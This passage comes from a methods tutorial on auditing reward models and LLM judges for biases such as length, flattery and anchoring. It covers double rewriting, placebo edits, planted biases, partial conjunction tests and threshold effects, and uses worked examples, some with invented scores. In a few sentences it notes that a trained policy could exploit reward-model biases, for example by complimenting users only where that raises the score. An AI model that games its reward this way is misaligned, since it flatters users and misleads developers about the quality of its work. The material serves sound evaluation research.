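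### Side effects that travel with the feature

Rewriting twice cancels the effects of changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as fixing typos. It cannot cancel the effect of facts that the rewriter adds when lengthening a response and deletes when shortening it, because only the longer rewrite contains them.

Imagine a reward model that ignores length but gives 0.5 points for polish and 0.8 for a few extra facts. The rewriter polishes everything, adds the facts whenever it lengthens an answer, and deletes them whenever it shortens one:

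| Starting answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without the facts | 2.0 | 3.3 (long) | 2.5 (short) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Long, with the facts | 2.8 | 2.5 (short) | 3.3 (long) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the content held fixed, length has no effect. Double rewriting removes the 0.5 points for polish and leaves all 0.8 for the facts. In general, if side effects contribute $\mu_1$ points on average when the rewriter adds the feature and $\mu_0$ when it removes the feature, the method estimates

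$$\tau + \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect. The theorem's first assumption makes $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ equal.

Several obvious checks would miss this failure. Both starting points give an estimate of 0.8, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Comparing each original with its second rewrite shows a gain of 0.5 both times, which reveals the effect of the polish but not of the facts. Reber and colleagues suggest changing the correlation between the target feature and an off-target one, as in their vowel test, to see whether the estimate changes. Here it would stay at 0.8 regardless of the mix of answers. That check can detect side effects that depend on the original text, but not ones that depend only on the direction of the rewrite.

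Comparing the claims in the two rewrites does reveal the problem. If the longer one regularly contains claims that the shorter one lacks, the estimate includes the value of those claims. An auditor who wants the total effect of lengthening may accept that, but the estimate still depends on which facts this rewriter added. An auditor who wants the effect of length with content held fixed needs stricter instructions. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies how to combine the verdicts of LLM judges, uses a shortening prompt that allows the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler and includes the instruction "Keep every fact, number, name and claim". It also checks that each rewrite has preserved what it should before accepting the pair.

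Two rewrites that make the same claims still don't isolate a feature if their style changes with it. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a 71-word answer explains why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. GPT-4o lengthened it to 117 words, mostly by repeating itself, and then cut that version to a tidy 56. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, in that order. The single-rewrite estimate favours the longer answer by 0.013 points, and the double-rewrite estimate favours the shorter one by 0.011. Both rewrites contain much the same explanation, so the reversal could mean that ArmoRM rewards brevity or that it penalises repetition, and a third rewrite by the same model wouldn't separate the two. Yang and colleagues argue that any edit expresses the feature in some particular wording, and double rewriting leaves that wording in the comparison.

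### When polish changes the effect itself

The second assumption fails if the feature is worth more in a polished response than in a sloppy one. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Polished | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If 70 percent of the responses in the dataset are sloppy, the average effect of length is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. But the rewriter polishes every response, so double rewriting compares polished long answers with polished short ones and estimates the effect as 1.0. The method correctly measures the effect on rewritten text, which differs from the effect on the responses the auditor sampled.

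To expose the interaction, the auditor can put the same typos back into both rewrites and score them again. In this example, the difference would fall from 1.0 to 0. Alternatively, the auditor can edit a small set of sloppy responses by hand, changing their length but leaving the mistakes in. Splitting the results by how sloppy the originals were will not expose the interaction, because the rewriter has polished both groups by the time the reward model scores them.

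The double-rewrite estimate can still be useful when there is an interaction. A policy that already writes clean prose will produce responses more like the rewrites than like a sloppy forum post, so 1.0 may be the more relevant number for predicting how training will change that policy.

### Rewrites that cannot go back

Removing a feature sometimes destroys information that the rewriter needs to restore it. Reber and colleagues give the example of an answer that lists five hit songs from the 2000s, with their artists and chart positions. GPT-4o was asked to make it less helpful and wrote, "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that version more helpful, it added a friendly opening and suggested exploring the songs, but listed none. ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the unhelpful version 0.059 and the supposedly helpful one 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore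 0.009 with double rewriting and 0.043 with a single rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate is the misleading one here, because it compares two responses that both fail to answer the question.

This happened more than once. In the paper's random sample of eight rewrites for helpfulness, seven of the original answers were labelled helpful. Making them less helpful lowered their scores by 0.038 points on average, and the second rewrite recovered none of that. In one case, the rewriter reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When asked for a more helpful version, it replied by asking what the user needed to know about pills. Seven answers are too few to show how often this happens, but such failures could account for part of the gap between the naive and double-rewrite estimates for helpfulness.

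The remedy is to check the target feature in the second rewrite as well as the first. For helpfulness or accuracy, the auditor can also give the rewriter the original answer as a source of the missing facts. This may bring back some of the original's wording and mistakes, so the auditor has to check for polish again. Features such as an opening compliment are much easier to reverse.

### How later studies use it

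Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for the five biases they tested, but their two instructions for vagueness are not opposites. One asks for a broad overview without much detail, and the other asks for more depth on a single aspect. The instructions themselves therefore introduce differences in content, so the first assumption cannot hold. An auditor can avoid some of this by writing the instructions as a pair that differs only in direction, such as "longer" and "shorter". Even these may not produce opposite edits, as the answer about stretching shows.

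He and colleagues replaced the second rewrite with a test in both directions. They treat a behaviour as well supported only if adding it raises the score of one response and removing it lowers the score of the other. With their best explainer for FsfairX, 65 percent of the proposed behaviours passed the addition test, 59 percent passed the removal test and 48 percent passed both.

Polishing biases the score differences for additions and removals in opposite directions, so it cannot by itself make both succeed. If responses with and without the behaviour gain equally from polishing, averaging the two differences would cancel the bias without a second rewrite. The vowel experiment does not meet this condition, because only the reviews that started with a vowel had typos.

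The two-way test can't separate the behaviour's effect from that of facts the rewriter adds and deletes along with it. He and colleagues also always add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, so a rewriter that merely pulled every response towards average quality would pass the test.

Liu and colleagues instead reserve one dimension of a learned representation for changes common to their rewrites, and they use control rewrites for some features. They also check whether lengthening and shortening have roughly symmetric effects inside the reward model. An auditor who rewrites twice can use the same check, but symmetric effects don't rule out a side effect that reverses along with the feature, as the example with the added facts shows.

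## Adding placebo edits, planted effects and several rewriters

Double rewriting passes both versions of a response through the rewriter, but it doesn't show how much the score moves when someone rewords a response without changing anything important. The auditor can measure this with a *placebo edit*, which alters about as much text as the targeted edit but leaves the target feature alone. If the placebo moves the score as much as the targeted edit does, the auditor has little evidence that the reward model responds to the feature itself.

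### A gender swap and a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues started with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped every gendered word and counted how often a language model changed its answer. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1 percent. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9 percent is not evidence of gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase. That gap was statistically significant, so the larger model may respond to gender, but in far fewer than 7.4 percent of cases.

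Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, which had found language models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. Its data contain 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. They used the study's four edits, which swap the patient's gender, remove it, add phrases such as "I think", or add exclamations and other colourful language. The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger change than a paraphrase of similar size produced, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model.

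The method might have found so little because it was insensitive, so the researchers tested it on cases with a known answer. They swapped the patient's gender again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87 percent of one model's answers and 96 percent of the other's. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers. The method also detected a real bias using 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that a model would answer "professor" by about 0.5.

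### Matching the size of the edit

A placebo has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5 percent of the tokens in the patient descriptions, the smaller model changed 6 percent of its answers about whether patients could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60 percent, it changed 14 percent. A placebo much smaller than the edit would therefore make the edit look important, and one much larger could hide the edit's effect.

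Some of the apparent effect of style came from changing more text. A second placebo put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each description. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the smaller model's answers 26 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the matched paraphrase did.

To match the sizes, the researchers measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share. They gave it up to 50 attempts, with feedback on how close each one came. This worked for small edits, but of the 196 edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 got a close match. In one extreme case, the colourful version of a 58-token description took 222 token changes, and the closest acceptable paraphrase took 142.

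Audits of length have the same problem, because a placebo cannot add words without lengthening the response. The auditor can test a smaller addition, such as one sentence, and use a placebo that replaces about as many words as the targeted edit adds. Alternatively, the auditor can score placebos of several sizes and measure how quickly the score changes with placebo size. In either case, the same rewriter should make the targeted and placebo edits, since rewriters differ in how much they polish.

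### From changed answers to reward scores

Yang and colleagues tested the answers of language models, but rewording can also change which response a reward model prefers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, and had a language model paraphrase all three texts. A reward model they had trained in the usual way then became less accurate at picking the better response, by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and 11.8 on safety questions. Some of this drop may come from the reworded prompts, which an audit of responses would leave unchanged.

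With reward scores, the auditor can subtract the placebo's effect directly. Let $y_i$ be an original response, $t_i$ the version with the target feature and $p_i$ the placebo version. The estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[r(x_i,t_i)-r(x_i,y_i)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[r(x_i,p_i)-r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

Suppose an auditor has a language model work flattery into six answers, and also has it paraphrase the same six answers without flattery. The scores are invented:

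| Answer | Original | With flattery | Placebo | Shift from flattery | Shift from placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
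| Mean | | | | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The flattering version scores 0.5 points above the original, and ordinary rewording accounts for 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.2 for flattery. The original's score cancels in the subtraction, so the last column is the flattering version's score minus the placebo's. Both versions have been through the rewriter exactly once, unlike in double rewriting.

A sign-flip test checks whether chance could explain six such differences. If flattery had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Only one of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences gives a mean as high as the 0.2 observed here, so the probability of getting a mean that high by chance is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses this kind of test to check whether altering the text systematically weakens a reward model's preference for better responses.

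### More movement or movement in one direction

In the medical tests, Yang and colleagues measured how much the answers changed, regardless of direction. In the biographies, they also measured the direction of the change. A feature can pass on one of these measures and fail on the other.

To find a feature that consistently raises or lowers scores, the auditor should compare its mean signed shift with the placebo's. Suppose a feature raises every score by 0.1, while the placebo moves scores up or down by 0.3 at random. The feature moves scores less than the placebo does, but a policy could gain that 0.1 on every response during training. Comparing the average sizes of the shifts, ignoring their signs, shows whether the reward model is unusually sensitive to the feature, perhaps in different directions for different prompts. For example, a feature that raises half the scores by 0.5 points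 and lowers the other half by 0.5 has a mean shift of zero, but it moves scores much more than a placebo that typically shifts them by 0.2.

The effect of a bad placebo also depends on whether the auditor measures the amount of change or subtracts mean scores. Yang and colleagues warn that their paraphrases may sometimes alter the meaning of a text. When the auditor measures the amount of change, this makes the test conservative, because the placebo changes more answers and a targeted edit has to exceed that higher number. When the auditor subtracts mean scores, a paraphrase that accidentally improves the response makes the estimated effect too small, and one that damages the response makes it too large. Auditors who use reward scores therefore have to check placebos for lost or added content as carefully as they check the targeted edits.

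LLM judges add another source of variation, because they can give different verdicts on the same text. The spread across repeated answers to the same question can be too low a baseline, because a paraphrase can also change the verdict. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase.

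### Control rewrites inside the reward model

Liu and colleagues subtract the effect of control rewrites before the reward model computes a score. Their system, BiasReducer, works on $h$, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes that score. For verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, they take the change in $h$ caused by the targeted rewrite and subtract the change caused by a matched control rewrite. For formatting and confidence, they use rewrites in opposite directions instead.

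In these models the reward is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h + b$, so subtracting in $h$ and then applying the weights gives the same number as subtracting the scores:

$$w^\top\big[(h(t)-h(y)) - (h(p)-h(y))\big] = \big[r(t)-r(y)\big] - \big[r(p)-r(y)\big]$$

Working with $h$ preserves more detail, because two edits can add the same 0.3 points by changing different parts of $h$. BiasReducer uses this detail to learn a separate dimension for each feature. It also reserves one dimension for changes that rewrites of different features have in common, so that general polishing does not end up in the dimension for, say, verbosity. BiasReducer doesn't use this shared dimension when correcting the reward model, but including it during training improved the corrected models on all three benchmarks tested. It had a smaller effect on the learned dimensions than the other parts of the training did.

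This approach works for side effects that many kinds of rewrite share. The extra dimension may not capture facts that the rewriter adds only when it lengthens a response. It could also absorb part of a real preference for confidence if every rewrite makes the text sound a little more confident.

### When the control doesn't quite match

A placebo edit is a kind of *negative control*, a comparison in which the effect under study should not appear. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, use negative controls to find out whether language models do better on published test questions because they saw them in training. They compare a model's accuracy on each published question with its accuracy on two new rewordings. A rewording may be slightly harder for its own reasons, so the observed gap $\Delta$ combines the effect of exposure $\tau$ with the effect of rewording $b$:

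$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

To estimate $b$, they wrote new questions, never published them, and reworded those under the same rules. No model could have seen the questions before, so any systematic gap between their versions must come from the rewording. But rewording might affect the new questions a little differently from the published ones. The researchers therefore allow the two rewording effects to differ by up to an amount $\rho$, which they call the *transport radius*. If $\Delta$ lies between $L_\Delta$ and $U_\Delta$, and the control gap lies between $L_C$ and $U_C$, then $\tau$ lies in the range

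$$\big[\,L_\Delta - U_C - \rho,\;\; U_\Delta - L_C + \rho\,\big]$$

An auditor can treat a placebo the same way. Suppose a larger version of the flattery audit estimates a shift of 0.40 to 0.60 points from flattery and 0.25 to 0.35 from the placebo. If the placebo is a perfect match, flattery adds between 0.05 and 0.35 points. If the placebo could be off by 0.05 points either way, the range widens to between 0 and 0.40, and the auditor can no longer be sure that flattery adds anything. Reporting this break-even error of 0.05 points lets readers judge whether the match was good enough.

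Ignoring the mismatch can produce intervals that often miss the true effect. In one simulation, Opoku and Banahene made the control gap wrong by 5 percentage points. Their interval contained the true effect only 44.5 percent of the time when they assumed a perfect match, but almost always when they allowed for a mismatch of 5 points.

The number of controls matters too. The researchers tested 200 published questions from each of two benchmarks but wrote only 60 control questions for one and 40 for the other. Uncertainty about the controls made most of their intervals very wide. If they had treated the control gaps as exact, they would have reported an effect of exposure for one model, based on a gap measured on 40 questions. They recommend using at least as many controls as test items, which is easy with a reward model because the auditor can make a placebo version of every response.

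Controls can share the effect that an audit is meant to measure. In one study, training four models on the exact wording of some test questions raised accuracy on that wording by 25 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen by 19 points. Comparing the two shows only the remaining 6 points. The estimated share of the effect that such a comparison misses is 76 percent, with an uncertainty range of 50 to 113 percent. The same thing will happen in a flattery audit if the supposedly neutral paraphrases also become warmer towards the user. Subtracting the placebo effect then removes part of the flattery effect, so the placebos also need to be checked for the target feature.

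### Planting an effect of known size

When an audit finds no bias, either the bias is absent or the audit could not detect it. A *planted effect* helps to tell these apart. The auditor adds a bias of known size and checks whether the audit detects it.

Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their study of hiring, lending and medical triage, which found no significant demographic differences in 40,726 requests to five language models. They added disparities of four sizes to the triage rankings and ran their analysis on the altered data:

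| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detects the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones include zero. The researchers acknowledge that the disparities reported in earlier work fall in this lower range. They therefore collected 12,000 more ranked positions for the hiring test, enough to rule out a penalty of the published size there. They could not rule out such a penalty for lending or triage.

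Planted effects can also show that a decision rule is too strict. Opoku and Banahene report that their rule for claiming exposure would detect a planted advantage of ten percentage points in only 5 to 11 percent of audits. Their finding that no model met the rule is therefore weak evidence that the models had no such advantage.

An auditor can plant a bias in a reward model with a few lines of code that add 0.3 points to the score of any response that opens with a compliment, then repeat the analysis. The estimated effect of compliments should rise by 0.3. If it rises by only 0.24, the share of responses that open with a compliment differs by only 80 percentage points between the edited and placebo versions, so some edits have failed or some placebos contain compliments. Wang and colleagues planted similar bonuses for openings such as "Sure", for headings and for lists, and added random noise.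 They were testing whether their system's search for biases would propose the right feature, rather than testing its measurements.

Another useful test is to plant a bias that the audit should ignore. For example, the program could add 0.3 points to responses without spelling mistakes and nothing for compliments. If the targeted edits and the placebos correct spelling equally often, the estimated effect of compliments will not change. If it does change, the audit is attributing the effect of spelling corrections to compliments. These tests are limited because the program adds the same bonus to every response that qualifies, whereas a real reward model may reward compliments only in polished answers.

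### Balanced assignment and order

Vohra and Ravikiran's apparent effect of −0.32 points came from a scheduling error, and it fell to −0.01 once they compared black and white names on the same applications. In the main study, they combined all 40 pairs of names with all 12 applications in each field, so each group had the same applications. To test different instructions, they used only a subset, and their rule for choosing it tied certain names to certain applications. This can happen, for example, when a program steps through 12 applications and 40 names together. The first application only ever gets names 1, 5, 9 and so on, because 12 and 40 are both divisible by four.

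As a result, the applications with black names were weaker. Under the original instructions, their ratings averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. In the main study, both averages were 3.18. The researchers later repeated the test with equal numbers of black and white names on every application, and the effect did not return.

An auditor of a reward model can make the same mistake by assigning one rewriter to the coding questions and another to the requests for advice, or by making placebos only for the shorter answers. The safest design applies every edit to every response. If that requires too many edits, the auditor can assign them at random, in equal numbers within each type of prompt. The auditor can then check for an unlucky or faulty assignment by comparing the average scores of the *original* responses in each group before looking at any effects.

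The order of responses needs balancing whenever a model sees several at once. In their disguised rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used a Graeco-Latin square, in which each racial group appears equally often at each quality level and in each list position. The 0.11-position advantage of being listed first therefore helped every group equally. They also ran a placebo version in which all four candidates had names from the same race and gender, and the "groups" were arbitrary labels. Any difference between those groups would be a false alarm.

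A reward model that scores responses separately has no order effect, but an LLM judge comparing two responses may have a large one. Suppose a judge prefers the flattering response 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The average preference rate is 65 percent, and the 30-point gap shows the effect of position. A judge that always chooses the first response would average 50 percent, the same as a judge indifferent to flattery, even though the test hadn't measured its preference for flattery. The auditor should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

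Whether the judge may declare a tie can matter even more. Chen and Xiao had language models compare résumés in both orders, sometimes forbidding ties. Without ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé, and a comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would suggest severe discrimination. With ties allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94 percent of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

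### Rewriters from different companies

A placebo measures the effect of general rewording, but it can miss an unintended change that a rewriter makes only when adding a particular feature, such as inserting a fact whenever it adds a compliment. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by having models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make the same edits. If all three sets of edits raise the score, an unintended change specific to one company's model is a less likely explanation.

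Simply pooling the edits would not be enough, because one rewriter with a very large side effect could produce a positive average by itself. Wang and colleagues instead test each rewriter's edits separately and require evidence from at least two of the three. For each rewriter they calculate a $p$-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. They put the three values in order, $p_1 < p_2 < p_3$, and double the middle one:

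$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2p_2$$

The doubling guards against the case where only one rewriter's edits have a real effect. In that case, the middle value can be below 0.01 only if at least one of the other two rewriters gets a value below 0.01 by luck, which has at most a 2 percent chance. Statisticians call this a *partial conjunction test*. Wang and colleagues tested 17 possible biases, so they also multiplied the result by 17 and counted a bias only if the final number was below 0.01.

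| $p$-values for the three rewriters | Twice the middle value | After multiplying by 17 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.0068 | Yes |
| 0.0000001, 0.02, 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.68 | No |

These values are invented. In the second row, the evidence from one rewriter's edits is overwhelming, but the evidence from the other two is too weak. The first row passes even though the third rewriter's edits gave no evidence of an effect, so an auditor should still publish all three estimates and read some of the edits whose results conflict.

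Agreement doesn't rule out a side effect that the rewriters share. All three models received the same instructions, and language models from different companies may well write in similar styles. Sometimes the edit itself forces a side effect. One feature in Wang and colleagues' study was a description of the common mistakes that get people caught. When a user asked how to avoid a speeding ticket, the original response was "I can't help with this." The rewriter added a sentence about obvious speeding and unused headlights, which turned a bare refusal into a partial answer. Any competent rewriter would have to do something similar, so all three would agree.

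The researchers found that the score changes from different rewriters were correlated across responses. Edits that changed the same feature would produce this correlation, but so would edits that shared a side effect. Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee a complete separation. Inserting a fixed phrase or having a person make the edits would help more than adding a fourth language model, because neither is likely to polish the rest of the answer the way a language model would.

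### Crossing a feature with a suspected confound

Once an auditor suspects a particular side effect, the most direct approach is to vary it on purpose. In a *factorial design*, the auditor writes a version for every combination of the target feature and the suspected confound. Suppose a rewriter that makes answers sound more confident also tends to add specific figures. For a question about how long a broken wrist takes to heal, the four versions might be as follows, with invented scores:

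| | No figures | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | It may take some weeks to heal. (1.0) | It may take six to eight weeks to heal. (1.8) |
| Confident | It takes some weeks to heal. (1.1) | It takes six to eight weeks to heal. (2.3) |

The rewriter's usual edit goes from the top left to the bottom right and raises the score by 1.3 points. With all four scores, the auditor can divide this gain. Let $r_{cf}$ be the score of a version, where $c$ is 1 if it sounds confident and $f$ is 1 if it has figures. The average effect of confidence is

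$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{10}-r_{00}) + (r_{11}-r_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.3$$

The same calculation for figures gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8+1.2) = 1.0$, so most of the 1.3 points come from the figures. The table also shows an *interaction*. Confidence adds 0.1 points without figures and 0.5 with them, a difference of 0.4. An auditor who reported only the average of 0.3 would miss that this reward model hardly rewards confidence unless the answer includes figures.

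A real audit would write these four versions for several hundred responses and average the results. Each version should also go through the checks for unwanted changes, since a rewriter asked to add figures may drop a qualification.

Vohra and Ravikiran used a two-by-two design to check whether the ties in their rankings were a specific response to race. They varied whether the candidates differed in race and whether the applications differed in quality. Differences in race did not affect the ties, and the models never tied sets of applications that differed in quality, so the ties depended on the applications having matching content.

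Chen and Xiao's design has more levels. They wrote 20 basic résumés and combined five cultural backgrounds with three strengths of cue, using two independently written texts for each combination. With one neutral version, that makes 31 versions of each résumé and 620 in all. The second text shows how much the result depends on one writer's wording. Someone auditing a reward model could do the same by writing two confident versions of each answer.

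Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of versions, so crossing a target feature with five suspected confounds would take 64 versions of each response. Most auditors will have to choose one or two confounds. To help them choose, they can compare the claims, length and formatting of a sample of targeted and placebo edits. A change that appears in half of the targeted edits and hardly any placebos is a much stronger candidate than one that is equally common in both.

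## Turning scores into a verdict: averages, preference rates and thresholds

Once the reward model has scored every pair, the auditor usually wants to summarize the score differences in one number. The obvious candidate is the mean difference. Some audits instead report the preference rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the target feature scores higher.

### When the average and the preference rate disagree

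The preference rate ignores how large the differences are. If the differences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rate is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A mean difference of 0.2 points gives a preference rate of 69 percent if the standard deviation is 0.4, but only 54 percent if it is 2. So a rate near 50 percent can mean the feature has little effect, or its effect varies a lot from pair to pair.

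The mean difference and the preference rate can point in opposite directions. Suppose an opening compliment raises the score by 0.1 points in 80 percent of pairs and lowers it by 1.0 point in the other 20 percent, perhaps because those prompts describe emergencies. The preference rate is 80 percent, but the mean difference is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12. If the compliment lowered the score by only 0.4 points in the emergencies, the mean difference would be zero. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as unbiased if an edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic leaves its expected score unchanged. By that definition, a judge with a mean difference of zero would be unbiased here, although it gives the version with the compliment a higher score in 80 percent of pairs.

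Which number matters depends on how developers use the scores. Training pushes a policy towards a higher average reward, so the mean change in score shows what the policy would gain by complimenting every user. But a policy can also learn to compliment users only on prompts where doing so raises the score, so a negative mean doesn't guarantee that training will discourage compliments. When developers use the scores to choose between two otherwise equal answers, the preference rate shows how often a compliment would decide the choice. An auditor who has the scores can report both numbers, along with the standard deviation and separate results for each type of prompt.

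If an LLM judge only picks winners, the auditor can only report a preference rate, which can hide a large disagreement about how much better the winner is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a human rater and an LLM judge scored the raw and refined versions of 20 code samples. Both preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the judge's average score gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to show whether the human or the judge was wrong, but the preference rates alone would have made the two appear to agree.

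### Scores near a cutoff

Developers often turn scores into decisions, for example by keeping only the responses that score above a cutoff. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how anchoring bias affects both scores and decisions. They had eight language models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. In one condition, they told the judge that the text was a revision and gave a made-up score for the earlier version, drawn at random from below the pass mark. The table shows how this changed the ratings of five of the judges. The standardised shift is the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation.

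| Judge | Mean shift (points) | Standardised shift | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |

The small Llama model's scores fell more than three times as far as Gemma's, but its pass rate fell only about half as much. A pass rate changes only when scores cross the pass mark. A drop from 4.0 to 3.9 turns a pass into a fail, while a larger drop from 3.5 to 3.2 changes no decision. An auditor who reports only pass rates is therefore measuring both the bias and the number of responses near the pass mark.

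### Equal averages and unequal pass rates

Cutoffs cause a deeper problem, which Heckman and Siegelman identified in studies of hiring. Even if two groups of applicants are equally good on average and employers treat them identically, one group can receive more callbacks because its members vary more.

Neumark derives this from a simple model. An employer sees the qualifications on an application but not the applicant's other qualities, and calls back if the total seems high enough. Let $q$ be how far the visible qualifications put the applicant above or below the employer's threshold. The other qualities follow a normal curve with mean zero, and their standard deviation, or *spread*, is $\sigma_B$ for black applicants and $\sigma_W$ for white ones. If $\gamma$ is the effect of discrimination, the callback rates are

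$$P_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q+\gamma}{\sigma_B}\right), \qquad P_W = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{\sigma_W}\right)$$

When $\gamma$ is zero there is no discrimination, but the rates are equal only if the spreads are equal or $q$ is zero. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, they are:

| Strength of the application | Callbacks with a spread of 1 | Callbacks with a spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 16% | 25% |
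| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the threshold | 84% | 75% |

A weak application succeeds only if the employer thinks the applicant has unusually good hidden qualities, and a strong one fails only if those qualities seem unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the group whose hidden qualities vary more. The study would therefore find a preference for that group if the researchers wrote weak applications, and against it if they wrote strong ones.

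Neumark confirmed this with simulated data, using the same two spreads and 2,000 applicants of each race. The standard analysis found discrimination against black applicants at low levels of qualification and in their favour at high levels, although the simulation contained none. In a real study, researchers can't easily predict the direction of the error, because they rarely know how their invented applicants compare with the people who normally apply.

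Employers in this model do call back one group more often, but Neumark argues that the difference shouldn't count as discrimination because it comes from the design of the study. Researchers send applications of nearly the same strength, whereas real applicants vary widely in their qualifications, so the gap would not carry over to real hiring.

### Where reward models are exposed

Neumark writes about employers, so extending the argument to reward models is an inference from the same arithmetic. The mean difference in raw scores is not affected by this problem, because a feature that only makes scores more variable does not change their mean.

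Filtering by score can favor a feature even when the feature doesn't change the mean score. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 without the feature and 1.2 with it, and that the mean is the same. A developer who keeps only responses above the 95th percentile of scores without the feature will keep 5 percent of the responses that lack it and 8.5 percent of those that have it. If half the responses had the feature before filtering, 63 percent of those that pass will have it. With a cutoff at the 99th percentile, the share rises to 72 percent.

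Best-of-N sampling also selects from the top of the score range. In the same example, the best of eight answers averages 1.42 points above the mean without the feature and 1.71 with it. A system choosing from a mixture of both kinds will therefore return answers with the feature more than half the time.

Because of this selection, the developer will see more of the feature in the chosen responses, but that does not mean the reward model adds points for it. To distinguish this selection effect from added points, the auditor can report the standard deviation of the scores with and without the feature. This should be calculated among responses to the same prompt, since best-of-N compares only those.

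Whether an LLM judge has this problem depends on what it compares. If it compares the two versions of a response directly and the differences between them are symmetric around zero, the preference rate is 50 percent however wide the spread. When there is a real preference, a wider spread moves the rate closer to 50 percent, but it cannot create a preference where none exists.

The problem returns when the judge compares each version with a third answer, as in a win rate against a fixed reference model, because that answer acts as the threshold. If it is one unit better than the average response, versions with a spread of 1 will beat it 16 percent of the time and versions with a spread of 1.5 will beat it 25 percent of the time. If it is worse than the average response, the more variable versions will win less often, so the choice of reference could reverse the audit's conclusion.

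### Neumark's correction

When hidden qualities vary a lot, an extra qualification changes fewer decisions, so the callback rate rises less steeply. Neumark therefore proposes sending applications of different strengths and comparing how steeply each group's callback rate rises, to see which group's hidden qualities vary more.

The table above has enough information to show how this works. First, the researcher converts each callback rate into the value of $z$ for which $\Phi(z)$ gives that rate:

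| | One unit below | One unit above | Rise in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 1 | 16% ($z=-1.00$) | 84% ($z=1.00$) | 2.00 |
| Spread of 1.5 | 25% ($z=-0.67$) | 75% ($z=0.67$) | 1.33 |

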